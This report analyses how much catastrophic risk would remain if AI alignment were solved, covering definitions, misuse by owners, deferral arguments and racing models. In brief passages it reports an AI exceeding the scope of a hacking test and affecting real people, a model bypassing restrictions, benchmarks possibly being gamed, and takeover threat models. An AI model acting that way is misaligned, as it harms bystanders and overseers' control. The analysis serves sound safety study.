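# How Much Catastrophic Risk From AI Would Remain if Alignment Were Solved

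## What it would mean to solve alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who build a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they want. Today the concern centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, because a system that capable could do enormous damage in pursuit of a goal nobody meant to give it.

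People disagree about how much risk of catastrophe would remain if researchers solved alignment. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity, or a lasting loss of most people's say over the future. Some expect this residual risk to be small because aligned AI would help with everything else. Others point to nuclear weapons, which still threaten whole countries although engineers know how to keep a warhead from going off by accident.

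Part of this disagreement is about the word "solved". It may mean that a single laboratory can build one advanced system that does what the laboratory wants, or that every advanced AI system on Earth is dependably good. The remaining dangers would be so different in these two cases that an estimate of residual risk means little unless the person giving it says which they mean.

### Aligned to whom

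*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the narrowest definition in common use. It calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when the AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do".

Christiano's definition of alignment depends on the word "trying". He compares the AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer but may misread an instruction or miss a harmful side effect. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano also allows that an aligned AI might set out to build another aligned AI and build an unaligned one by mistake, which matters a good deal for catastrophic risk.

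Christiano deliberately chose the narrow meaning to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. He thought the problems he left out were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the narrow property "intent alignment", the term this report uses. The drawback of this narrow meaning is that an assistant could sincerely and skillfully persuade its operator of a mistaken moral theory and still be intent-aligned.

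The definition also leaves open who the operator is and whether anything besides the operator's wishes should constrain the AI. The choice of alignment target, meaning whose wishes or which rules the AI is aligned to, answers both questions. The main candidates are the wishes of whoever controls the system, a body of rules or laws, and an ethical ideal.

A system that serves its controller's wishes also reflects the controller's faults. The controller might be a private user, a company or a government, and the wishes of different controllers can conflict. For example, a company that sells access to an AI may want it to refuse some customer requests.

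Rules can restrain the controller too, but rules have gaps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), imagines an AI company whose rulebook, read literally, requires the AI to lie about its own safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The people who wrote the rulebook never considered that situation, so it is hard to say what they intended, just as it is hard to say what the American founders intended for technologies they never imagined. Carlsmith thinks the most serious cases are easier, because if the rulebook happened to imply that the AI should kill everyone, its writers would obviously have rejected that. A harder problem is that whoever can rewrite the rules indirectly controls the AI.

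An AI aligned to an ethical ideal would do what is right even when its controller and the law require something else. In the strongest version, which Carlsmith calls "complete alignment," the AI fully shares the values people would endorse after reflecting as well and as long as possible. Some alignment researchers have thought complete alignment was necessary because they expected a superintelligence to pursue its long-term goals to extremes, beyond anyone's power to restrain or correct it, so that even a small error in its values would ruin the future. Carlsmith doubts several steps of this argument. He thinks people may be able to limit what such a system can do, give it plain prohibitions such as a ban on lying, and keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. If he is right, nobody has to settle ethics before building a useful superintelligence, but the ethics of whoever it answers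 to will matter a great deal.

### Four claims inside one word

By Carlsmith's fairly modest standard, people have solved alignment if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get the main benefits from them, and have avoided a loss of control. Carlsmith defines loss of control as rogue AI systems becoming the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended.

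One developer can meet this standard while others do not. Carlsmith gives examples of how its success could come too late: a rogue AI may already be loose, the developer may have too little power compared with more reckless ones, or its safe method may not keep up in an ongoing race. He also allows that a totalitarian regime could solve alignment in his sense and use the result mainly for bad ends.

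So it helps to pull apart four claims that people make with the one word.

1. A method exists: a careful developer can reliably build advanced AI that pursues its alignment target.
2. The method is cheap. Its safety cost, meaning what a developer gives up in time, money or performance by using it, is small.
3. Everyone able to build advanced AI uses it.
4. Outsiders can check that a given system is aligned, and to whom.

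Whether a safety method is competitive and whether every developer uses it are separate questions. Carlsmith describes a demanding standard, "fully competitive safety", under which careful developers can keep pace even with extremely incautious rivals because safety puts them at almost no disadvantage. But a careless developer can still skip such a method, and a well-enforced law could make everyone adopt a much more burdensome one.

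Checking that a system is aligned is a separate achievement, and it requires both a test and access to the evidence. No adequate test exists yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure an AI system's readiness to work against the people in charge of it, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training has taught the models to game them. Access is limited for commercial reasons. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the group could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it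 from helping other developers. Although that study was about the speed of research, an inspector trying to convince the public or a hostile government that a system was aligned would probably run into the same obstacle, since the most convincing evidence about a system is often what its owner least wants competitors to see.

The table below assumes that a method exists and shows what the other claims add. The last two rows leave out cost because it no longer affects which systems go rogue once everyone uses the method, though a high cost would make it harder to keep everyone using it.

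| What holds besides the method | What this removes | What this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Rogue behaviour in systems whose developers pay for the method | Rogue AI from developers who skip it; harm that controllers intend; no way to tell careful developers from careless ones |
| It is cheap | The main commercial reason to skip it | Careless or hurried developers; harm that controllers intend; claims of safety that nobody can confirm |
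| Outsiders can check | Doubt about which of the systems open to inspection are aligned, and to whom | Developers who refuse inspection or will not pay for the method; harm that controllers intend and nobody has the power to stop |
| It is cheap and outsiders can check | Most excuses for not using it; much of the difficulty of enforcing a law that requires it | Builders beyond the law's reach; harm that controllers intend, including governments that write the law |
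| Everyone uses it | Rogue AI, apart from honest mistakes | AI systems that serve hostile or conflicting aims; rivals who cannot confirm what each other's systems will do |
| Everyone uses it and outsiders can check | Rogue AI, and hidden loyalties in AI systems | Open conflict between owners of AI; harm that controllers intend; honest mistakes; slow changes that no single owner intends |

The phrase "harm that controllers intend" appears in most rows because none of the four claims says anything about what the controllers want.

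### One obedient system, three owners

Suppose a government, a company and a criminal gang each own a copy of an AI that is extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks. Each copy is perfectly intent-aligned, meaning it tries to do exactly what its owner wants.

The government tells its copy of the AI to prepare an attack that would switch off a rival's power grid and air defences. The copy does so, which is consistent with intent alignment. Carlsmith gives a starker example, in which a dictator hands the army to an AI general and the general invades a neighbouring country. If the dictator wanted the invasion, the general has not gone rogue. It would go rogue if it ignored the dictator's orders or refused to hand the army back when asked.

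Suppose a company asks an aligned AI for an advantage over its competitors. The AI will not do anything its owners would be horrified to learn about, which protects them from the disasters an AI could cause by reading instructions literally. But if the owners would be glad to have their competitors' private correspondence, the AI will get it for them, so the competitors are not protected.

A gang that wants ransom money from hospitals could depend on its copy of an aligned AI more than on any human accomplice it has had. Carlsmith gives an extreme example of this kind of case, in which a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world. The AI would behave just as a rogue AI might, but it would not be rogue on Carlsmith's definition because the cult intended all of its behavior.

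Making alignment cheap would change little here, except that the gang would pay less for reliability. Universal use would ensure that no copy turned on its owner or escaped to pursue its own aims. That would greatly benefit everyone, but the hospitals would still lose their records. Outside checks would help most with the government and the company, since the gang would not submit to an inspection. A rival that could confirm that the government's copy was set up only for defence would have less reason to strike first, and a regulator could deny the company permission to run a copy that broke into networks on request.

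Changing the alignment target does more. A copy aligned to the law would refuse the gang, and it would refuse the company wherever the break-in was a crime. Whether it refused the government would depend on whose law it followed and who could amend that law. A copy aligned to a sound ethical ideal might refuse all three owners. But solving alignment lets whoever aligns an AI choose its target, whether they want to defend the hospital or attack it, and a gang would choose obedience.

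In the rest of this report, "solved alignment" means only that a method exists by which a careful developer can reliably build advanced AI that pursues its alignment target. This definition leaves open how much the method costs, who uses it, whether outsiders can check the result, and which target people choose. A stronger definition would settle by assumption much of what people disagree about.

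### Whether the assumption makes sense

Some researchers reject even the modest version. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann (2026) objects to the idea that people can solve alignment once and for all and then safely go ahead with AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of AI development, expresses this idea when it calls for a halt until alignment is solved. Großmann's argument has three steps, each meant to hold even if the one before it fails.

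Großmann argues that there is no single, stable set of human values or intentions for an AI to be aligned with. People disagree about which values an AI should follow, what they want is hard to infer from their behavior, and their values change over time. AI can itself change the preferences by which people later judge its conduct. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that an AI was misaligned. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people at the time could reasonably have called it aligned, and a later disaster involving transformers would not show that they were wrong. Großmann finds choosing principles through a fair process more plausible than searching for the one correct value system, but someone would still have to define a fair process.

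Next Großmann grants a fixed target and argues that nobody can guarantee that an AI will meet it. Some support comes from the theory of computation. Deciding whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property across every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known procedure does it quickly as the networks grow. For systems able to run any program, the problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can always return the right answer. Großmann also argues that training uses imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and that even rare failures add up at scale. A system used a billion times a day would fail a thousand times daily if it failed once per million uses.

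These results bear less on the assumption than they first seem to, because they concern worst-case guarantees and "reliably" requires less than proof. Großmann also concedes that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Hospitals rely on surgeons without proof of what each one would do in every possible operation. The argument from scale is harder to dismiss, because millions of copies of one AI share its weaknesses in a way that surgeons do not. A method that left a real chance of a catastrophic failure somewhere among those copies would not count as solving alignment.

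Großmann's last step is to argue that serious harm could occur even if alignment succeeded. An acceptable action can create a feedback loop. For example, police who go where past records show crime may record more crime because they are there, and more of them may then be sent back. Agents that are each aligned can also behave badly as a group. Großmann cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria, although developers had trained the underlying models on a written set of ethical principles. Großmann admits that no study of this kind showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The examples also fall far short of catastrophe. They make it likely that some harm would remain if alignment were solved, but they give little idea of how much.

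The best reply to the denial is that a hypothetical can be worth examining even if it never comes true, and Großmann's last step is itself an example. If a great deal of catastrophic risk would remain even with a working alignment method, then better laws, institutions and agreements between states are worth pursuing now, whether or not alignment research succeeds, which is close to Großmann's own practical conclusion. If very little would remain, alignment research deserves a larger share of the effort than it would otherwise get. The hypothetical does not give a lower limit on the risk people face today, because an AI that follows orders more faithfully is also more useful to someone with harmful aims, so progress on alignment could raise some dangers as it lowers others. Großmann's point about moving targets would also still apply if alignment were solved, because an AI may pursue its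 target faithfully for decades while changing the people who set it.

In late 2026 alignment is still far from solved. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That summer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a British government test of hacking skills in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

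## The case that aligned AI would handle the remaining dangers

The most hopeful answer is that very little risk would remain, because aligned superintelligence would deal with the other dangers. People also use this hope as a reason to work only on alignment today. They argue that if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and nobody will be left to benefit from a better treaty on biological weapons or from work on any other problem. They also argue that if it is aligned, people can use it to address biological weapons, war and everything else far better than anyone could now, so working on those problems today is premature.

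In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject this deferral argument, but they say the outlook behind it is common among people who expect superintelligence, and they think it is often right about particular problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, someone who searches for drugs by hand today helps patients only until the AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed the earlier work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Compared with that, the work of a few hundred people writing policy papers can look negligible.

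Let p be the chance that superintelligence is aligned, and let D be the good that today's work on a problem other than alignment would do in that case, beyond what the AI would have achieved without it. If a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out the benefit, the work is worth p × D. A pessimist who puts p at 10% should therefore value the work at a tenth of D. To show that the work is wasted, the pessimist has to show that D is close to zero. The formula leaves out any catastrophe that happens before superintelligence exists, whose damage wouldn't depend on p. Once alignment is solved, p is high, at least for careful developers, so the value of the work depends almost entirely on D and on what happens before then.

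### Who holds something close to it

Some writers accept only the half of the argument that concerns misalignment. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first, since the builder would not control it. They see little point in worrying about what people would wish for, because developers are "extremely far from being able to metaphorically 'make wishes'" with such a system. But this judgment is about present methods, and it gives no reason to think the wishes would turn out well if somebody could make them. MIRI's call for a halt also raises a policy problem that people cannot leave for superintelligence to solve.

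Even some supporters of a halt reject the claim that aligned AI would handle the remaining dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a long pause because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. It adds that other problems would need attention during the pause even if alignment were solved quickly, and it warns that an aligned superintelligence could concentrate power.

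The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that aligned AI could "do much to enhance humanity's collective safety against global threats". He expects it to predict the consequences of decisions that affect the whole world, help governments avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

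Bostrom's simplest model counts only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 more if it is launched and they survive. Launching it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone at once is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 more years averages out to 42.

The 1,400-year life expectancy assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, which leaves almost no room for later catastrophes. If aligned superintelligence instead left a 1% chance each year of an event that killed everyone, life expectancy would be about 93 years, and the acceptable risk at launch would fall from 97% to about 57%. With a yearly chance of 2.5%, even a perfectly safe launch would not lengthen lives. This comparison is a little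 unfair to Bostrom, who thinks the background risk without superintelligence is also rising and is not counted in the 40-year life expectancy he uses for that case. Still, his case for going ahead depends heavily on the residual risk being tiny.

The same assumption affects how fast people should want superintelligence to arrive. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay gives people more time to solve alignment but leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, such as synthetic biology. On his account, delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. Solving alignment would seem to settle the question in favour of speed, though the case would be weaker if people could use aligned AI to start wars or seize countries, because those dangers would also count as risk from AI.

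The optimism of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, only partly supports the deferral argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), one of the best-known accounts of how much good AI could do, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to cure diseases and speed up the growth of poor countries. But he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because conflict has two sides and AI can help both. He hopes a coalition of democracies will get ahead and stay ahead, which requires people to act before the most powerful systems exist.

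In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) supposes that AI going rogue is no longer a worry, and then describes mass murder by terrorists, seizures of power and economic upheaval as dangers that people would still have to prevent. He hopes AI will help with some of this. He sees taxes and other economic policies as temporary measures until AI can help people redesign markets so that everyone benefits. He also expects rapid progress to have side effects that nobody can foresee, and hopes that "we can use AI itself to anticipate and prevent these problems". But he assumes that the AI is trustworthy, works on people's behalf and is not controlled by an oppressive government, and he adds that success is not guaranteed. Amodei, who heads a leading laboratory, would therefore leave some of the work to aligned AI, but he wants companies and governments to act on most of these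 dangers first.

### Dangers that arrive before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse first reply that AI will not go from useless to superintelligent overnight, and that some dangers may appear when it is capable enough to cause them but not to prevent them. For example, AI might distort public debate before anyone can use it to govern its effects on that debate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most important example is a seizure of power. A small group could use AI of middling ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. If a perfectly aligned superintelligence arrived a few years later, it could in principle work out how to restore a fair balance of power, but it would belong to the people who had upset that balance, and they would not ask it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because taking power is easier for an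 AI when it is helping people who already have a good deal of it.

A supporter of deferral can fairly reply that AI of middling ability would also help people expose plots and strengthen computer security, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how often the plotters would win. But defenders have to stop every plot until superintelligence arrives, because a group that seizes power and then controls the superintelligence may need to succeed only once. The reply would also fail if the plotters had better AI than everyone else, as the leaders of an AI company might.

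An AI aligned to the law might refuse to serve such rulers, but if they controlled the developer before the system was finished, they could choose an alignment target that would let it serve them. Solved alignment would then make them more secure, because they would not have to fear their AI turning on them.

Biological weapons pose a similar timing problem. Amodei expects only limited help from defence because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, make vaccines and organise treatment for huge numbers of people, though he allows that future technology could change this. Superintelligence might well design a much better vaccine or air filter, but somebody would still have to manufacture and distribute it, and an attack could come first.

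People can sometimes deal with bad timing by postponing the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for the time being, so that people could consult superintelligence before deciding who gets what. This would be sensible, but somebody has to negotiate the agreement in advance.

### Chances that close early

Some problems will arise late but are easier to deal with now. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many armed drones they build later. They also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood for nearly 60 years. But that agreement's long life is weak evidence that a rule would hold once breaking it became enormously profitable, because for most of those years nobody could have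 made money by mining or settling other worlds.

The slowness of institutions is a better reason to start early. New treaties and agencies take years to set up, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. In 2020, a key American regulatory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a delay that better scientists could not have shortened.

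People are also slow to understand new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 had happened with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Leaders would have had much less time to understand each new weapon before deciding what to do about it. AI advisers could explain things quickly and well, but a minister would still need time to learn enough to judge the advice.

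Who holds office may matter most. Politicians serve terms of several years, company heads often stay about as long, and replacing either can take months or years. If an intelligence explosion lasts only a year or two, the people in charge at the start will probably stay in charge for most of it. Voters, investors and employees can influence beforehand who those people are, but engineers may lose their influence once AI does their jobs. Rivals may also find it easier to agree to share power while neither knows who will win.

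This part of the reply applies even if AI causes no early disaster. If superintelligence arrived in a peaceful world, particular people would still control it, and some of them would use it for much better purposes than others.

### Who gets the help, and who listens

An aligned superintelligence can solve a problem for the world only if someone with access asks it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse think access could be limited to the leaders of AI companies or to influential people in one country, or it could be open to anyone if developers published the trained models. If only a few people had access, it would be hard to hold them accountable. Widening access would let more people keep them in check but would also give more people help with dangerous projects, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to be as wide as possible without increasing other catastrophic risks.

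Governments may also struggle to use the best AI models even when those models are available. In 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best public models, partly because of procurement and data rules. During an intelligence explosion, a delay of even a few months could leave a government relying on much weaker advice than the company it was trying to regulate.

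Leaders would also have to take the advice. They could already do better by listening to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. As AI becomes more persuasive, people may also learn to distrust its persuasive arguments and so reject sound ones. There is some evidence that AI can change minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cut people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But those people had little to lose by changing their minds, unlike a president whose AI adviser recommends giving up some power. Intent alignment also lets the president ask for a different kind of advice.

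### What can wait

The argument for leaving problems to aligned AI holds in some cases. Amodei's 2024 essay offers a way to identify them, which is to ask how much greater intelligence helps with a task and what else the task needs, such as physical experiments, data, or people's willingness to change. A problem can safely wait for aligned AI if it arrives late, if solving it mainly takes more thinking, and if the people who control the AI want to solve it.

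| Problem | Could it do its worst before superintelligence arrives? | What a solution needs besides thought | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | It is not a catastrophic danger | Trials and manufacturing | Yes |
| Dangers from advanced nanotechnology | Probably not | Rules that rivals will accept | Mostly |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | Equipment, factories, trained staff | No |
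| A seizure of power with AI | Yes | Limits on people who may not want them | No |
| Leaders without access to good advice, or unwilling to take it | Yes | Trust, and changes to official rules | No |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think work on nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences can mostly wait, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in these fields now. They also think work done now can help AI solve a problem sooner. Collecting good data or stating the problem precisely may save months, which could matter a great deal if the danger is near. Leaving the solution to AI is more defensible when people prepare for it now.

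Someone could accept all these objections and still spend a career on alignment. While alignment remains unsolved, an extra researcher may do more good there than on pandemics or constitutional law, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give no figures that would settle the comparison. That gives some people a reason to specialise, but it does not show that solving alignment would also solve the other problems. The worst of those problems could leave the wrong people in charge of the AI that was expected to solve them.

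## The case that competition would leave safe methods unused

Aligned AI can help with other dangers only if developers build it, and competition gives them a reason not to. If safe methods are slower or more expensive than careless ones, a developer who uses them may lose customers and investors to one who doesn't. Even if every engineer in the industry knew a reliable method of alignment, some of the most powerful systems could still go rogue because their developers skipped it to save time.

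### The price of a safe method

Many researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the time and money that developers give up for safety. A developer may delay a release to test for longer, or lose revenue by using computing power for monitoring instead of selling it to customers.

Safe methods may also reduce a model's performance. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers like an assistant that doesn't give up easily, but the same persistence can lead it to bypass a restriction.

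A developer alone spends the money and time that a safe method requires, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone. So a developer who skips the method keeps the whole saving and bears only a small share of the expected harm. This would be true even if the world had a single developer. Competition strengthens the incentive to skip safe methods, because a company that uses them also falls behind those that don't. Whether it falls behind depends on how its spending and delays compare with its rivals', so a law that doubled every company's testing time would leave their order roughly as it was.

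### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works properly.

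In the model, every team is free to choose complete safety, and a team that does so never causes a disaster. All the disasters therefore come from teams that could have prevented them, so the model fits the assumption of solved alignment well.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

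Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s in either case and the team cares about the owner by the amount e. But the team has also added ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain, s × e × ε/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

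s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful while weak teams take risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and it reduces safety only as much as competition from the runner-up requires. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

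The table shows the chance of disaster these formulas give when μ is 2, meaning the widest possible gap in skill counts twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
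| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ (the importance of skill) at 6 and e (enmity) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to about 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

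Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. A team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks, and a leader that can't see anyone close behind has less reason to hurry. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today the leading developers know a good deal about one another because anyone can test the models that companies release, although they keep their strongest models to themselves.

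In the model, the risk also falls if safe methods slow teams down less. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, and halving that penalty has the same effect as doubling μ. For five hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving the penalty lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, and cutting it to two fifths of the original removes the danger. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the same two cuts lower the chance only from 67% to 45% and 39%, because the two leading teams are sometimes almost tied, and then even a small gain from skimping on safety can decide who wins.

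Nobody has measured μ or e for the real AI industry, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The race in the model also happens only once, so the teams cannot learn from a near miss, and no government oversees them. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and see what goes wrong, which should make them more careful than the teams in the model, at least about failures that show up early and on a small scale.

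### How a breakthrough gets used up

A second model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, underlies a web tool from Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition. The group asks readers to imagine that researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and share it with every company and government. In this scenario, the AI systems in use a few years later are as dangerous as before. The tool lets users explore how this could happen.

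Their explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster, for example. The extra risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but in a race between companies it can cancel all of it, because a safer technology lets each company push for more performance at the same risk, and its rivals have to follow.

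This example uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than the original model. Two firms compete to sell an AI, and each chooses how capable to make its own, up to a technical limit of 300 points. A firm's chance of winning the market is its share of the two firms' total points. Every 3 points of capability in the winner's AI add one percentage point to the chance that it causes a disaster, in which case the winner gets nothing.

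Both firms settle at 100 points, with a 33% risk of disaster. Each then has a 50% chance of winning and a 67% chance that its AI works if it wins, so it collects the prize 33.3% of the time. If one firm alone moved to 90 or 110 points, its chance of collecting the prize would fall to about 33.2%.

Now researchers publish a breakthrough that halves the risk at every level of performance. If both firms stayed at 100 points, the risk would fall to 17%. But either firm can raise its chance of collecting the prize from 41.7% to 45% by moving alone to 150 points. One does, its rival responds, and they settle at 200 points each, where the risk is 33% again. Further breakthroughs eventually reduce the risk, because the firms reach the technical limit on performance.

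| Points of performance for each percentage point of risk | What each firm chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 points | 33% |
| 6, after one breakthrough | 200 points | 33% |
| 12, after two | 300 points, the limit | 25% |
| 30, after several more | 300 points, the limit | 10% |

Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern in the original model. Safety improvements may not increase total safety until companies can no longer easily get more performance by taking more risk. Oddly, this means safety research may help most when companies are careless, because careless companies are already at that limit. If the limit in the example had been 100 points from the start, the first breakthrough would have halved the risk.

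In the second row, users get an AI that is twice as capable in exchange for the risk. A law could lower that risk, which the breakthrough alone does not do. If the winner had to pay a penalty worth twice the prize after a disaster, both firms would settle at a risk of 11%, with or without the breakthrough. In the original model, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on quite restrictive assumptions.

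Risk compensation can occur only if companies can gain something by accepting more risk. If a method removed the risk of rogue behaviour at every level of performance, with no delay, expense or loss of performance, no company could get ahead by being careless, and this danger would disappear. But assuming that alignment is solved means only that a reliable method exists. If the method takes a few months to apply or lowers performance by a few points, a hurried company can still avoid the delay or the loss by applying it partly or not at all.

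### Whether racing pays

These models assume that winning is worth a lot. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a response to people who think the United States should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. The paper uses AGI to mean AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of intellectual work.

They first set out their opponents' view as a table of payoffs for two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then better for each country whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

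Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a payoff of 2 is too high when both countries race, so they lower it to 1. They list five catastrophic risks that racing would raise. Aligning every frontier system would by itself remove only one of them, takeover by misaligned AI. The other four are misuse of aligned AI, wars to stop a rival from getting AGI, a cascading breakdown of social systems, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Most of these need political responses, and racing leaves less time for them.

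That change alone does not resolve the dilemma, because a mutual race is still worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does unless racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint or a mutual race is worse than losing. There are arguments for both conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make the payoff for a mutual race negative. They are unsure whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. Their main reply is that no opponent is certain to race, and that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely.

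They also doubt that the winner would gain very much. A country might need a large lead to dominate its rivals, and leads may be hard to keep. Improving the best AI may get harder and more expensive while catching up stays easy. A rival can train its own model on the leading model's outputs, or steal the leading model. They put AI companies' computer security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A rival might also sabotage the leader's project.

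In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, small leads have two opposite effects. If the winner cannot dominate the losers, losing is less frightening, so enmity (e) falls and teams are more careful. But the lead (Δ) also falls, which makes the leader less careful. The leader's safety depends on Δ/e, so it would not change if both fell by half. Whether small leads make a race safer therefore depends on whether leaders believe that losing would be bearable. President Trump does not seem to believe this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described AI as a competition between the United States and China with no "second place".

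### Promises with an exit

Companies' written safety rules show that they feel this pressure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. At the "High" level, it must have safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

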